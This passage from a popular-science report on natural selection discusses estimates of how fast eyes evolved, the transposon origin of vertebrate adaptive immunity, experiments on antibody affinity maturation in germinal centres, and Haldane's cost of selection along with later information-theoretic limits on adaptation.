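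If two correct letters must come up together, the average wait is 676 tries. If the population keeps the first correct letter and then waits for the second, each letter takes 26 tries on average, or 52 in all. Every intermediate in Nilsson and Pelger's series improves on the one before, so selection can keep each gain in the same way. Uncertainty about each step would lengthen the process but not make it hopeless.

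Nilsson apparently also recommended a standard textbook, D. S. Falconer's *Principles of Quantitative Genetics*. The book is relevant because variation enters the calculation through *V* and *h*², although Berlinski dismissed it. In each generation, some animals have slightly deeper pits than average and others slightly shallower ones, so there is variation in whichever direction improves vision, and offspring inherit part of the difference. Berlinski's objection does identify an assumption in the equation, which is that the necessary variation is always available for every kind of change. A real population might wait a long time for a mutation that puts a transparent protein in the right place.

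Berlinski also doubted that selection would stay constant for hundreds of thousands of generations. Evidence that selection in the wild often changes direction supports him. If reversals cancelled nine tenths of the selection on eyes, the estimate would rise to 3.6 million generations. Berlinski did not deny that eyes evolved, but he said that neither he nor Nilsson and Pelger had any idea whether random variation and selection could produce one in 350,000 generations.

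In a bachelor's thesis in physics at Indiana University, *Approximating the Evolution Time of the Eye*, Rhodes (2007) tested the estimate with genetic algorithms, which are programs that breed candidate solutions through random variation and selection. Rhodes concluded that a calculation without randomness underestimates the time by at least a factor of five because it ignores routes that are best only locally. A population on such a route can stall on a minor peak, which cannot happen in Nilsson and Pelger's model because they laid out the path in advance. Five times their figure is about 1.8 million generations. The bias Rhodes describes is real, but an undergraduate thesis is modest evidence for the factor of five.

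In *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application*, Chang, Abalusi and colleagues built a web tool that lets users change the model's assumptions and compare the resulting times with the fossil record. Their preliminary results supported the original estimate. They cautioned that the model covers only the geometry of an isolated eye and that a more exact estimate would have to include the eye's nerve circuits and other structures needed for vision.

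### How eyes actually evolved

The fossil record allows ample time for any of these figures. The oldest known trilobites, from about 521 million years ago, already had compound eyes, made of many small units, each with its own lens. No convincing eyes are known from before the Cambrian period, which began about 539 million years ago. The gap of about 18 million years is roughly fifty times the original estimate at one generation a year. Making selection ten times weaker and applying Rhodes's factor of five would together lengthen the estimate enough to just about fill that gap. The soft-bodied ancestors of trilobites rarely left fossils, however, and may have had eyes earlier, so the gap is not a firm limit.

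Camera-type eyes, in which a single lens serves the whole retina, are nearly as old. *Four camera-type eyes in the earliest vertebrates from the Cambrian Period* (2026) examined fish-like fossils from China, about 518 million years old, and interpreted two dark spots between the animals' main eyes as a second pair of eyes with lenses. The corresponding organ in humans is the pineal gland, which lies deep in the brain and helps control sleep.

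Biologists think eyes of some kind arose independently 50 to 100 times, according to *The evolution of the eye*. This fits Nilsson and Pelger's conclusion that the optics can evolve quickly. But animal eyes generally detect light with proteins from one ancient family, the opsins, so most lineages began with a working light detector, as the model assumes.

Nilsson's later paper *Eye evolution and its functional basis* (2013) divides the history of eyes into four stages according to the tasks that light-sensitive organs make possible. Sensing the overall level of light is enough to set a daily rhythm or judge depth in water. Sensing the direction of light lets an animal steer towards or away from it. Low-resolution vision helps it find its way around and avoid obstacles, and high-resolution vision lets it recognize prey, predators and mates. Each task needs more light-gathering and more nerve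 processing than the one before. A lineage's eyes may therefore stay at one stage for hundreds of millions of years if its members have no use for the next task, and the pace of eye evolution depends on behaviour as well as optics.

A recent simulation supports this view and, unlike the 1994 paper, includes random mutation. In *What if Eye...?* (2025), Tiwary, Young and colleagues, including Nilsson, evolved the eyes and nervous systems of simulated animals together. Animals that had to find their way through a maze evolved compound-type eyes spread around the body, while those that had to tell objects apart evolved sharp camera-type eyes. Lenses appeared once mutations could alter the optics, because a lens lets an eye gather more light while keeping the image sharp. The simulation's generations cannot be translated into those of real animals, so the work gives no new estimate of the time,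 but it shows that random variation can produce a lens without a predetermined route.

The vertebrate eye probably evolved by a less direct route than the model's. In *Evolution of the vertebrate retina by repurposing of a composite ancestral median eye* (2026), Kafetzis, Nilsson and colleagues argue that an early ancestor of vertebrates lost its paired eyes when it became a sedentary filter feeder. It kept light-sensitive cells in the middle of its head, and new paired eyes evolved from these cells when its descendants became active swimmers again. If they are right, the human retina evolved partly from an organ that did a different job.

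The arrangement of the retina also reflects its history. In vertebrates the photoreceptors point away from the incoming light, and their nerve fibres run across the front of the retina. The fibres pass back through the retina to reach the brain, and there are no photoreceptors where they do so. In each human eye, this blind spot is about ten times as wide as the full moon appears. Coyne pointed to these features in *I get creationist email* (2018), in reply to an optometrist who had praised the eye's perfection. The octopus eye, which evolved separately, has no blind spot because its photoreceptors face the light and its nerve fibres leave from behind.

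The difference arises in the embryo, where the octopus retina forms from a fold of skin, while the vertebrate retina grows out of the developing brain. The brain begins as a sheet of cells that rolls into a tube, with the outside of the sheet becoming the tube's inner surface. The photoreceptors point towards the inside of the tube, which puts them at the back of the finished retina, facing away from the lens. Turning the retina around would require rearranging an early stage of development on which the rest of the eye depends. Any intermediate form would probably see worse than the existing eye, so selection would remove it.

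The backward arrangement may harm vision less than critics of the eye's design sometimes suggest. It puts the photoreceptors next to a layer of pigmented cells that nourishes them and renews their light-sensitive chemicals. Kristian Franze and colleagues reported in 2007 that long cells running through the retina guide light to the photoreceptors, which reduces scattering. In the centre of the human retina, where vision is sharpest, the overlying nerve layers are pushed aside. These features make the arrangement work well, but the blind spot remains. People rarely notice it because the two eyes' blind spots do not overlap and the brain fills in what is missing.

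## How did selection build immune systems, and how do they use selection themselves?

Slow, cumulative selection built the vertebrate immune system, which has many parts that depend on one another, as the eye does. Unlike the eye, it also runs a much faster selection process of its own. During an infection, the cells that make antibodies mutate and compete inside the animal's body, and within weeks the survivors make antibodies that bind the pathogen many times more tightly than the first ones did.

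### Why a fixed set of receptors is not enough

All animals defend themselves partly through innate immunity, which uses receptors that their genes encode in finished form. One such receptor detects flagellin, a protein in the whip-like tails of bacteria. According to *Multiple evolutionary routes to immune diversification across animals*, innate receptors work immediately, change little over evolutionary time and mostly recognize features that many microbes share.

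Finished receptors are less useful against features that microbes can change, because microbes evolve much faster than their hosts. The bacteria in Lenski's flasks go through about 2,400 generations a year, or 72,000 in one 30-year human generation. Bacteria inside a body usually grow more slowly, but still far faster than humans reproduce. A receptor variant with a 1 percent advantage needs hundreds of generations to become common, and by then the microbe it recognized may have changed many times. The ancient DNA described earlier shows some of this pressure, since selection on human genes was concentrated on immunity and sometimes reversed direction within a few thousand years.

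Some viruses also evade the immune system directly. According to Rockefeller University's *New understanding of B cell mutation strategies could have implications for vaccines*, HIV mutates constantly and hides its key targets under a coat of sugars. It also carries few spikes, the surface proteins that antibodies bind. *The low spike density of HIV*, a modelling study, suggests that HIV may have evolved so few spikes because of how antibodies improve when helper T cells are scarce, but a model can only show that this explanation is possible.

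Vertebrates have a second defence, adaptive immunity, in which the genome encodes a process for making receptors instead of the receptors themselves. Each animal makes a huge variety of receptors at random and multiplies the cells whose receptors fit a pathogen.

### Receptors assembled from segments

An antibody is a protein with two kinds of chain, heavy and light, whose tips bind a target molecule, or antigen. B cells carry antibodies on their surface, and some of their descendants release them into the blood. A fertilized egg has sets of short DNA segments, labelled V, D and J, instead of a finished gene for the tip of either chain. *Paradoxes of Immunity* (Shilov and Nedospasov, 2026) describes how each developing B cell joins one V, one D and one J segment to encode the tip of its heavy chain, and one V and one J segment to encode the tip of its light chain.

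The enzyme RAG, which consists of the proteins RAG1 and RAG2, makes the cuts. Each segment is next to a signal sequence made up of a block of seven DNA letters, a gap of 12 or 23 letters, and a block of nine. RAG cuts at two of these signals, the cell discards the DNA between the chosen segments, and repair enzymes join the ends. Another enzyme adds random letters at the join.

Suppose a genome has 40 V, 25 D and 6 J segments for the antibody heavy chain, close to the human numbers. Combining one of each gives 6,000 possible heavy chains. Pairing these with about 300 possible light chains gives about 1.8 million antibodies, not counting the variation from random DNA letters added where the segments join. One extra V segment would add 150 heavy chains, so each accidental duplication of a segment could be slightly useful.

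T cells assemble their receptors in the same way, but most of these receptors recognize protein fragments that other cells display on molecules called MHC. Some T cells kill infected cells, while helper T cells stimulate B cells and other immune cells. Random assembly also produces T cells that would attack the animal's own body, so maturing T cells encounter samples of most of the body's proteins. Those that react either die or become cells that suppress such attacks.

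### An enzyme descended from mobile DNA

Since the late 1970s, biologists have suspected that this cutting and joining began with a transposon, a stretch of DNA that can move from one place in a genome to another. Many transposons carry the gene for a transposase, an enzyme that cuts the transposon out at its marked ends and inserts it elsewhere.

Kapitonov and Jurka (2005), in *RAG1 Core and V(D)J Recombination Signal Sequences Were Derived from Transib Transposons*, found support for this idea in the Transib transposons, which occur in fruit flies, sea urchins, hydra and other species. The core of RAG1, about 600 amino acids long, resembles the Transib transposase, and the two enzymes share the three amino acids that do the cutting. Kapitonov and Jurka also traced the signal sequences beside the V, D and J segments to the ends of an ancient Transib transposon.

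Transib transposons have no gene for RAG2. But in *Discovery of an Active RAG Transposon Illuminates the Origins of V(D)J Recombination*, Huang, Tao and colleagues described a transposon, ProtoRAG, that carries genes related to both RAG1 and RAG2. They found it in lancelets, small fish-like relatives of the vertebrates. *Functional regulation of an ancestral RAG transposon ProtoRAG* reports that its ends have blocks of seven and nine DNA letters like those of the signal sequences. ProtoRAG is also still active, so it is strong evidence that such a transposon existed and worked.

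*Different sea urchin RAG-like genes were domesticated to carry out different functions* describes the leading hypothesis, in which one transposon supplied the RAG genes and also split an ancestral receptor gene by inserting itself into it. Such an insertion normally ruins a gene, but the transposon's own enzyme could cut it out again, and imprecise repair would leave a slightly different receptor in each cell.

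*A Synthetic Platform for Antibody Junctional Diversification Beyond Natural Constraints* lists other steps that had to follow: the loss of the ability to insert DNA elsewhere, the duplication of the whole genome, and the repeated duplication of individual segments. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Transposon Molecular Domestication and the Evolution of the RAG Recombinase*, compared RAG with ProtoRAG's enzyme and identified particular amino acids and regions that RAG gained or lost as it evolved its present role. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How RAG1/2 evolved from ancestral transposases to initiate V(D)J recombination without transposition*, examined nearly the whole RAG enzyme and found that RAG2 helps regulate it.

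Martin, Le Targa and colleagues, in *Insights into RAG evolution*, caution that biologists do not understand the timing and order of these changes well. According to *Immunity*, a 2026 review, one end of RAG1 probably came from a second, unrelated transposon. *Guardian of the Genome* proposes instead that RAG and the Transib transposons evolved together. The shared ancestry of RAG and the transposases is much better supported than any particular history of how RAG acquired its present function.

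### The separate system of lampreys and hagfish

Lampreys and hagfish are the only living vertebrates without jaws, and their ancestors split from those of jawed vertebrates about 500 million years ago. They have adaptive immunity but no RAG and no MHC. Unlike the receptors of jawed vertebrates, theirs are shaped like horseshoes and built from repeated units rich in the amino acid leucine.

*Variable lymphocyte receptor B system in the gut of the sea lamprey* (Velthuijzen, Fontenla-Iglesias and Rast, 2026) describes how lampreys assemble the receptor that serves as their antibody. The inherited gene is incomplete, with a gap of about 12,000 letters. Each developing cell fills the gap with pieces copied from a stock of about 430 partial sequences on three chromosomes. The resulting receptors are about as diverse as the antibodies of jawed vertebrates. When researchers disabled the enzyme CDA2,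 lampreys did not assemble the gene. CDA2 is a relative of AID, the enzyme that mutates antibody genes in jawed vertebrates, so both lineages use enzymes from the same family to alter their receptor genes.

Randomly assembled receptors seem to have evolved at least twice, because the two kinds are structurally unrelated. The cells that carry them may have a common origin, however, and Velthuijzen and colleagues leave open how much of the resemblance between lamprey and jawed-vertebrate cells is due to convergent evolution. The insertion of the RAG transposon may have been a rare accident, but lampreys evolved randomly assembled receptors without it. This complex ability did not depend on a particular set of intermediates, just as the digital organisms reached the function EQU by many routes.

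### Large events and small steps

Some steps in the evolution of the immune system were large. The transposon's arrival was a single mutation that brought in a working enzyme. A whole-genome duplication is also a single event, and it doubles every gene at once. Velthuijzen and colleagues report a consensus that one such duplication happened before the ancestors of jawed vertebrates split from lampreys, and that another happened in those ancestors afterward. Some biologists call the appearance of adaptive immunity an immunological "Big Bang" because it was quick by evolutionary standards.

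These events are still compatible with cumulative selection. The enzyme was already good at cutting DNA at marked places because earlier selection had favoured transposons that could move. Genome duplication provided spare gene copies for later mutations to change, as gene duplication did in the evolution of lenses. The size of a mutation also doesn't determine how strongly selection favours it. The selection coefficients of these events are unknown, and a very large mutation can spread through a population with a 1 percent advantage, or by drift.

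Other changes were probably more gradual. Each added segment enlarges the range of receptors a little, and the enzyme's adaptation involved changes to individual amino acids. Living fish also show that some parts can work without others. According to Shilov and Nedospasov, fish mutate their antibody genes during an immune response but do not form germinal centres, the clusters of cells where mammals do this. Unlike mammals, fish also cannot switch an antibody from one class to another.

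Some fish have lost parts of the immune system that mammals depend on. Cod have no MHC II genes and no working copy of CD4, so they lack the usual way for helper T cells to recognize antigens. Their AID enzyme is also inactive. Yet cod make antibodies after vaccination and can resist a bacterium that causes disease in fish. Shilov and Nedospasov think selection probably did not favour the loss of MHC II in cod, and they discuss drift in small populations as an alternative.

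Anglerfish species have lost adaptive immunity genes to different degrees. Species whose males and females live independently keep a full set. Those with dwarf males that attach temporarily have lost AID. Those whose males fuse permanently with the female have also lost genes that killer T cells need, and some have lost RAG. A strong immune response might reject an attached male, so selection probably favoured these losses, though one anglerfish without dwarf males has also lost several immune genes. Anglerfish suggest that animals can survive with partial adaptive immune systems, but because these species lost genes their ancestors had, they do not show how the parts first came together.

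### One cycle in a germinal centre

Several days after an infection begins, B cells whose receptors happen to bind the invader gather in lymph nodes and the spleen and form germinal centres. A typical one has about 2,000 B cells, divided between a dark zone and a light zone. Each cycle has four steps:

1. B cells divide in the dark zone, while AID causes mutations in their antibody genes. The rate is about one mutation per 1,000 DNA letters per division. The tips of the two chains take up about 700 letters, so there are roughly two new mutations for every three daughter cells.
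2. The cells move to the light zone, where other cells hold samples of the antigen on their surface. B cells with tighter-binding receptors tend to capture more of it.
3. The B cells break up the captured antigen and display the fragments to helper T cells. There are few of these, so the B cells compete for their help.
4. Cells that receive no help die. The others return to the dark zone and divide again, more often if they captured more antigen.

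*A multiscale spatial modeling framework for the germinal center response* gives two or three as the usual number of divisions in step 4, with a range of one to six. The process often ends after a few dozen rounds of mutation, according to *Trade-offs in antibody repertoires to complex antigens*, but it can continue for weeks and sometimes months. By the end, average binding strength has risen by several orders of magnitude. Immunologists call this affinity maturation, where affinity means how strongly an antibody binds its antigen.

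Most of the mutations do not help. A model in *Optimality of Mutation and Selection in Germinal Centers* assumes that 50 percent have no effect, 30 percent kill the cell and 20 percent change affinity.

### Replaying the process 119 times

DeWitt, Vora and colleagues (2026), in *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape*, tested how repeatable affinity maturation is. They engineered mice whose B cells all carried the same genes for an antibody against a chicken protein. They transferred 500,000 of these cells into each of a group of mice that could not form their own germinal-centre B cells, then immunized these recipients with the protein. After 15 or 20 days, they read the antibody genes of 8,744 B cells from 119 germinal centres.

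They used yeast cells to test the effects of almost every possible single amino acid change in the antibody. About 36 percent of the changes at least halved either the affinity or the amount of antibody on the cell surface, and only 3.6 percent at least doubled the affinity. For a B cell, harmful changes therefore outnumber helpful ones by about ten to one.

The median affinity nevertheless rose in 117 of the 119 germinal centres. The average gain was about sevenfold at day 15 and tenfold at day 20, when the typical cell had seven mutations. DeWitt and colleagues also simulated the same germinal centres with mutation but no selection. By day 20 the simulated cells had lost about four fifths of their original affinity, so selection made affinity about fifty times higher than it would otherwise have been.

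Selection between individual cells was not very accurate. In some germinal centres, the descendants of one cell took over within days, which immunologists call a clonal burst. The cells that started the largest bursts at day 15 had an average affinity rank of only 66 out of 100 in their germinal centres. But when DeWitt and colleagues compared the most successful cell in each centre with its closest competitors, the successful cell tended to have gained more affinity. A small bias repeated over thousands of selections gave a reliable result, much as a weak advantage outweighs drift over enough generations.

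Mutation limited which changes selection could act on. How often a change appeared in the germinal centres correlated much more strongly with how readily the relevant letters mutated (0.67) than with its effect on affinity (0.22). Of the 104 most useful changes, 64 required at least two letters to change within the same three-letter unit, and fewer than 2 percent of the cells had any of these. As in the HEAD-to-TAIL puzzle, selection rarely reaches a change whose intermediate steps bring no benefit. Even after ten weeks, when the cells typically had 18.5 mutations, the best ones had improved mainly by combining changes that had appeared earlier in other cells.

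DeWitt and colleagues also showed that the survivors' family trees give a misleading history. In the trees, affinity appeared to rise quickly and then level off. A model fitted to cells sampled directly at eight times between day 5 and day 70 instead showed affinity falling slightly and then rising gradually. Early cells with living descendants were mostly the unusually good ones, so the trees made early progress look faster than it was. Near the end, recent harmful mutants had not yet died out, which made progress seem to stall.

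The replay followed a single antibody, which had fairly high affinity from the start, and left out competition with B cells that recognize the antigen in other ways. DeWitt and colleagues estimated the affinity of cells with more than one mutation by adding up the effects of the single mutations. These estimates were wrong by a factor of about four on average, but the errors mostly cancelled out across many antibodies, so the averages are more trustworthy than the figure for any one cell.

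### Copying the best cells without changing them

Clonal bursts raise a problem because a cell that divides ten times without returning to the light zone copies its DNA ten times with no selection in between.

At the accepted mutation rate, about two thirds of daughter cells inherit an unchanged sequence for the tip of the antibody's heavy chain at each division. After ten divisions, only 18 of a founder cell's 1,024 descendants would still have its original sequence. Since most mutations are harmful, such a burst of divisions should ruin the antibody that triggered it.

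Pae, Schwan and colleagues (2025), in *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting*, found that B cells temporarily stop hypermutating during bursts of rapid division. In 12 germinal centres where one cell's descendants had taken over, an average of 32 percent of the dominant clone's cells still had the founder's heavy-chain sequence. Only 21 of 120,000 simulations with a constant mutation rate produced as many unchanged cells as the matching real germinal centre.

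They then forced some B cells into a burst by giving them extra antigen in a way that guaranteed strong help from T cells. These cells' mutation rate fell from 0.67 to 0.12 per daughter cell. Mutation stopped almost entirely for the first 48 hours, while the cells were multiplying, then resumed at a nearly normal rate. Pae and colleagues found that mutation happens in a brief resting phase after a cell divides, and that cells in a burst skip this phase until their last division. A cell therefore goes through about one round of mutation per visit to the dark zone, however many times it divides there.

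The researchers simulated 1,000 germinal centres in which cells mutated only after the last division of each visit, and 1,000 in which cells mutated after every division. Average affinity was markedly higher in the first group. At the end of a burst, cells differed from their founder by an average of 0.57 mutations in the first group and 7.7 in the second. The first group's family trees contained even more unchanged cells than real ones, so real bursts probably suppress mutation strongly but not completely.

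Merkenschlager, Pyo and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Regulated somatic hypermutation enhances antibody affinity maturation*. They began with a theoretical model and tested it in mice immunized with SARS-CoV-2 vaccines or a standard test antigen. B cells with high-affinity antibodies divided more but mutated less per division. According to Rockefeller University, the team still has to confirm the finding in humans.

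These experiments show how a population can keep its gains while it continues to vary. As in Elsberry's phrase program, unchanged copies keep the best version from being lost, but a burst produces those copies by separating copying from mutation. The cell first copies a good antibody up to a thousand times, and then most of the copies mutate slightly or not at all before selection tests them again. If mutation continued during the copying, each cell would accumulate several untested mutations, and the harmful ones would usually outweigh any improvement.

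### The slow case and the fast case

The two processes differ in nearly every quantity that this report has used to describe selection.

| | Origin of adaptive immunity | Affinity maturation |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genomes of whole animals | Antibody genes of B cells in one animal |
| Time | Up to about 50 million years | Weeks to months |
| Generations | Perhaps 10 million | About 20 divisions by day 20 |
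| Advantage per generation | Unknown, possibly 1 percent or less | About 19 percent for doubled affinity |
| Result | New receptors, enzymes and cell types | An existing antibody that binds more tightly |

The figures for the slow case are rough. Estimates place the origin of the RAG-based system between 450 and 500 million years ago, and the figure of 10 million generations assumes that all 50 million years were available and that a generation took five years. Nobody can measure the selection involved, and the nearest evidence is the ancient human DNA, in which the median favoured variant had an advantage of about 0.4 percent per copy.

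The advantage in the fast case comes from DeWitt and colleagues, who estimated that a line of B cells with ten times its competitors' affinity doubles relative to them about once a day. Pae and colleagues measured 3.9 divisions in three days in ordinary germinal centres, or 1.3 a day. These figures imply a selection coefficient of about 0.19 for a mutation that doubles affinity and about 0.77 for one that raises it tenfold. Even with tenfold higher affinity, a single cell's descendants would take about ten days, by compound growth, to make up half of a 2,000-cell germinal centre.

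DeWitt and colleagues also found that growth stops increasing once affinity is about 1,000 times its starting value. They could not tell whether even tighter binding is useless or whether the supply of antigen and T-cell help has declined by then.

Affinity maturation is fast because both selection and mutation are strong, but it changes very little. Seven mutations alter about 1 percent of the 700 DNA letters under selection. *Somatic hypermutation unlocks antibody specificities beyond the primary repertoire* (Zuo, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) reports that the process can sometimes do more than strengthen an existing match, producing antibodies for targets outside the range of the original receptors. But it works only on antibody genes, and it depends on gene segments, enzymes and helper cells that slower natural selection had already built.

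The mutations also occur in B cells, not in eggs or sperm, so an animal's offspring do not inherit its improved antibodies. Some improved B cells survive as memory cells and protect the animal against later infections. The offspring inherit the original gene segments and the ability to repeat the process.

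## Does weak selection put a ceiling on what can be built?

Weak selection could limit adaptation in two ways. It could slow adaptation, so that the same organ takes longer to evolve, or it could impose a ceiling, a level of adaptation that the population never passes however long selection continues. Biologists have proposed limits of both kinds. The limits on rate depend mainly on how many offspring a species can spare and on whether its genes recombine. The ceilings come from mutation and genetic drift, which keep undoing what selection has achieved.

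### The cost of replacing one gene variant

In 1957 Haldane asked how many deaths selection needs in order to replace one gene variant with another. Suppose that one of the 1,000 beetles is dark and that *s* is 0.01. Each pale beetle is then about one percentage point more likely to die young than a dark one. If the dark share is *p*, there are *N*(1 − *p*) pale beetles, and selection causes about *sN*(1 − *p*) extra deaths in that generation. Haldane called these selective deaths, and he also counted the offspring that a less fertile parent fails to produce.

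The dark share grows by about *sp*(1 − *p*) per generation. Adding up the selective deaths from the starting frequency *p*₀ until the variant is almost fixed gives

$$\sum sN(1-p) \approx N\int_{p_0}^{1}\frac{dp}{p} = N\ln\frac{1}{p_0}$$

The selection coefficient drops out of the total because a stronger advantage causes more deaths per generation but over proportionately fewer generations. Replacing the pale beetles takes about 6,900 selective deaths whether the advantage is 1 percent (at most 10 deaths per generation over some 1,400 generations) or 10 percent (up to 100 per generation over about 145). The total changes only when selection is extremely strong. Haldane later calculated that it falls by nearly 30 percent if one genotype is twice as fit as another.

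*Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) traces how Haldane turned this sum into a limit on the speed of evolution. For a variant that starts at one in 10,000, the sum is 9.2 times the population size in organisms with one copy of each gene, and 18.4 times in a typical case with two copies. Haldane allowed for up to 30 times the population size. He then assumed that selection could remove only about 10 percent of a population per generation over the long run, which gives one substitution (the complete replacement of one variant by another) every 300 generations. At that rate, the 364,000 generations in Nilsson and Pelger's estimate for the eye would allow about 1,200 substitutions.

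### The dispute over 300 generations

In 1968 Kimura compared the proteins of living mammals and estimated that their lineages had replaced one DNA letter about every two years, far faster than Haldane's limit. He concluded that most replacements were neutral. Drift can carry a neutral variant to fixation without any selective deaths, so the limit would not apply to it. Matheson and colleagues point out that this solution now looks less secure, because recent studies attribute a large share of protein changes to selection.

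The geneticist Warren Ewens found a flaw in the limit itself in 1970. Haldane had measured the strength of selection by comparing the average individual with one that carried every favourable variant then spreading. If 100 variants are spreading and each has reached half the population, only one individual in about 10³⁰ has them all, so no population contains one. Ewens compared the average with the fittest individual that is likely to exist. In a population of a million, that individual's fitness is about 4.9 standard deviations above the average. If one substitution finishes every *n* generations, the variance in fitness is about *s*/*n*, and Haldane's 10 percent cap becomes

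$$4.9\sqrt{\frac{s}{n}} = 0.1$$

With *s* = 0.01, the population can complete a substitution about every 24 generations, with about 115 variants spreading at once. With *s* = 0.001, it can complete one about every 2.4 generations, but more than 11,000 variants must be spreading at once. On this account, weaker selection on each variant allows faster evolution overall if enough variants are available.

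Other objections concerned how many deaths each substitution requires. John Maynard Smith argued in 1968 that one death can count towards many substitutions if an individual with several inferior variants is much worse off than the separate disadvantages would suggest. In his model, the least fit half of the population died in every generation, and the survivors could always replace them. Matheson and colleagues note that this makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from the variants' combined effects and how much from the unlimited supply of offspring. Kimura and Crow report in *Natural selection and gene substitution* that the mathematician William Feller thought the true number of deaths might be much lower than Haldane's figure, because Haldane had ignored changes in population size.

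Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein rebuilt the limit in 1971 without the imaginary ideal individual. They started from reproductive excess, the offspring a population produces beyond those it needs to replace itself. If each adult has *k* offspring that survive ordinary accidents, the population can lose *k* − 1 of them to selection, and the shortest possible interval between substitutions is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/p_0)}{\ln k}$$

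A 10 percent excess (*k* = 1.1) gives 97 generations for a variant that starts at one in 10,000. Haldane's own method gives 92 for the same organisms, so correcting his reasoning hardly changes the result. The estimate therefore depends on whether 10 percent is realistic.

Haldane had little evidence for that figure. Matheson and colleagues tested it with data on 517 genetic lines of thale cress, a small weed, grown in eight combinations of place, water supply and crowding. For each line, they counted how many more plants died than in the best line under the same conditions. These extra deaths made up 8.5 to 95 percent of all deaths, with the highest share in crowded, dry pots in Madrid. If 95 percent were sustainable, *k* would be about 20 and the interval about three generations. But the plants were not growing in the wild, where more deaths are accidental, and a weed makes far more seeds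 than a mammal has young.

The supply of useful variants can also determine how fast a population adapts. *Nunney* (2008), from The Panda's Thumb, summarizes simulations in which the biologist Leonard Nunney kept changing the environment of a population with one to seven traits under selection. The number of beneficial mutations arising per generation mattered more than anything else he varied, including how fast the animals could reproduce. Nunney added that when this number is far below one, even a small increase in habitat can greatly improve a population's prospects.

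### From deaths to bits

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, reinterpreted Haldane's cost as information. The calculation that gave ten bits for the dark beetle's fixation gives log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, for a variant that starts at a frequency of one in 10,000. Fixing that variant takes *N* ln 10,000 selective deaths, where *N* is the population size, so the population gains about 1.44 bits for every *N* selective deaths.

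Kimura estimated that deaths from selection normally amount to about 20 percent of the population per generation, which implies a gain of roughly 0.29 bits of genetic information each generation. He estimated that higher animals had accumulated about 10⁸ bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began. At two bits per letter, that is enough to specify 50 million DNA letters, less than 2 percent of the human genome.

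Later writers have proposed similar limits. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates his 1995 result that the genetic information expressed in part of an organism typically grows by a small fraction of a bit per generation, even with sexual reproduction. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an online essay, reaches a similar figure by counting offspring. If a couple has 16 children and two of them reproduce, selection can supply at most three bits. The essay puts the usual figure for mammals at around one bit, shared among all the variants in the gene pool.

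The physicist David MacKay showed in 1999 that such limits are far too strict for species that mix their genes. Suppose 10,000 genes each have a right form and a wrong form, equally common, and in every generation the half of a population of 1,000 with fewer right forms dies. At the start, an animal has 5,000 right forms on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The survivors of the first round average about 5,040.

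If the animals reproduce by copying themselves, selection soon exhausts this variation. The best of the original 1,000 has about 5,160 right forms. After about ten halvings, nearly all the animals descend from it or from animals like it, and further progress requires new mutations. If the animals reproduce sexually, each generation shuffles the surviving genes into new combinations, some of them better than any before. The average keeps rising, by about 30 right forms per generation at first, and reaches nearly 10,000 in around 250 generations.

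The sexual population has then gained about 10,000 bits, or 40 per generation, although killing half the animals amounts to only one bit of selection. Each right form had an initial advantage of only about 1.6 percent. De Vladar and Barton (2011) report in *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* that the maximum gain under this kind of selection grows with the square root of the number of genes in sexual populations, but is about one unit per generation in asexual ones. They also note that Kimura's link between deaths and bits holds for asexual populations but breaks down with recombination, the shuffling of genes between parents. Carvajal-Rodríguez (2024), in *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*, credits MacKay with showing that recombination speeds up the gain.

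### Information as a departure from neutral evolution

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derived a more general bound that applies to both sexual and asexual populations. They imagine evolving the same population many times with selection and many times without it. Drift and mutation make every run different, so each case gives a probability distribution of outcomes. The information accumulated by selection is the KL divergence, *D*, of the distribution with selection from the one without it. If selection always puts specific letters at *n* positions in the DNA and leaves the rest random, the information is 2*n* bits. If it only makes some letters a little more likely, each position contributes a small fraction of a bit.

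The outcome can be the state of the whole population, the genome of one individual or a trait such as body size. Hledík and colleagues proved that the information in a trait can't exceed the information in the genome, which can't exceed the information in the population. A limit on the information in the population therefore also limits the other two.

Their bound comes from measuring the divergence of a population's entire history in two ways. Working forwards, it equals the divergence at the start plus the amount that selection adds in each generation. Working backwards, it equals the divergence of the final state plus the divergence of the routes that lead there. The two totals are equal, and the contribution from the routes can't be negative. It follows that

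$$D(X_T) - D(X_0) \le \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} D(X_{t+1}\,|\,X_t)$$

where *X*ₜ is the population's state in generation *t*. The terms on the right are the costs of selection in each generation. However the population evolves, the information it gains can't exceed the sum of these costs, and it gains less if selection changes the route without changing the destination. Driving a variant to fixation in 100 generations instead of 1,000 adds to the cost, but the variant is equally fixed in both cases.

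To calculate one generation's cost, Hledík and colleagues treat reproduction as a series of random draws, in which each newborn draws a parent from the population. Selection makes fitter parents more likely. The cost per draw, *C*, is the KL divergence between the choice of parent with selection and without it. For a population that is 10 percent dark, with *s* = 0.01, it is about six millionths of a bit. Since there are *N* draws,

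$$\text{information gained per generation} \le kNC$$

where *k* is 1 for asexual organisms and 2 for sexual ones if selection acts on both parents. When selection is weak, *C* is about 0.72 times the variance in relative fitness. The limit is therefore proportional to population size multiplied by variation in fitness.

This limit is about *N* times higher than the early ones, but a population only comes near it if selection on each gene is weak. In the dark beetle example, if the 1,000 beetles drift like an ideal population of that size, an advantage of *s* = 0.01 raises the mutation's chance of fixation from 0.1 percent to about 2 percent. That is a gain of roughly 0.06 bits, averaged over successes and failures. The matching limit, averaged the same way, is about 0.14 bits, so selection achieves more than 40 percent of it. Selection gains about 430 bits per unit of *C*, and with an even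 smaller advantage this figure would approach 1,000 bits, the population size.

If the birds instead eat every pale beetle at once, the dark beetle's descendants take over in one generation. That is worth ten bits, but the cost per draw is also ten bits. The population gains only one bit per unit of cost because selection has forced all 1,000 draws towards the same parent, when the first draw alone would have settled the outcome. Hledík and colleagues also calculated that the lowest-cost way to give a variant a particular chance of fixation is to weaken selection once the variant is common and unlikely to be lost.

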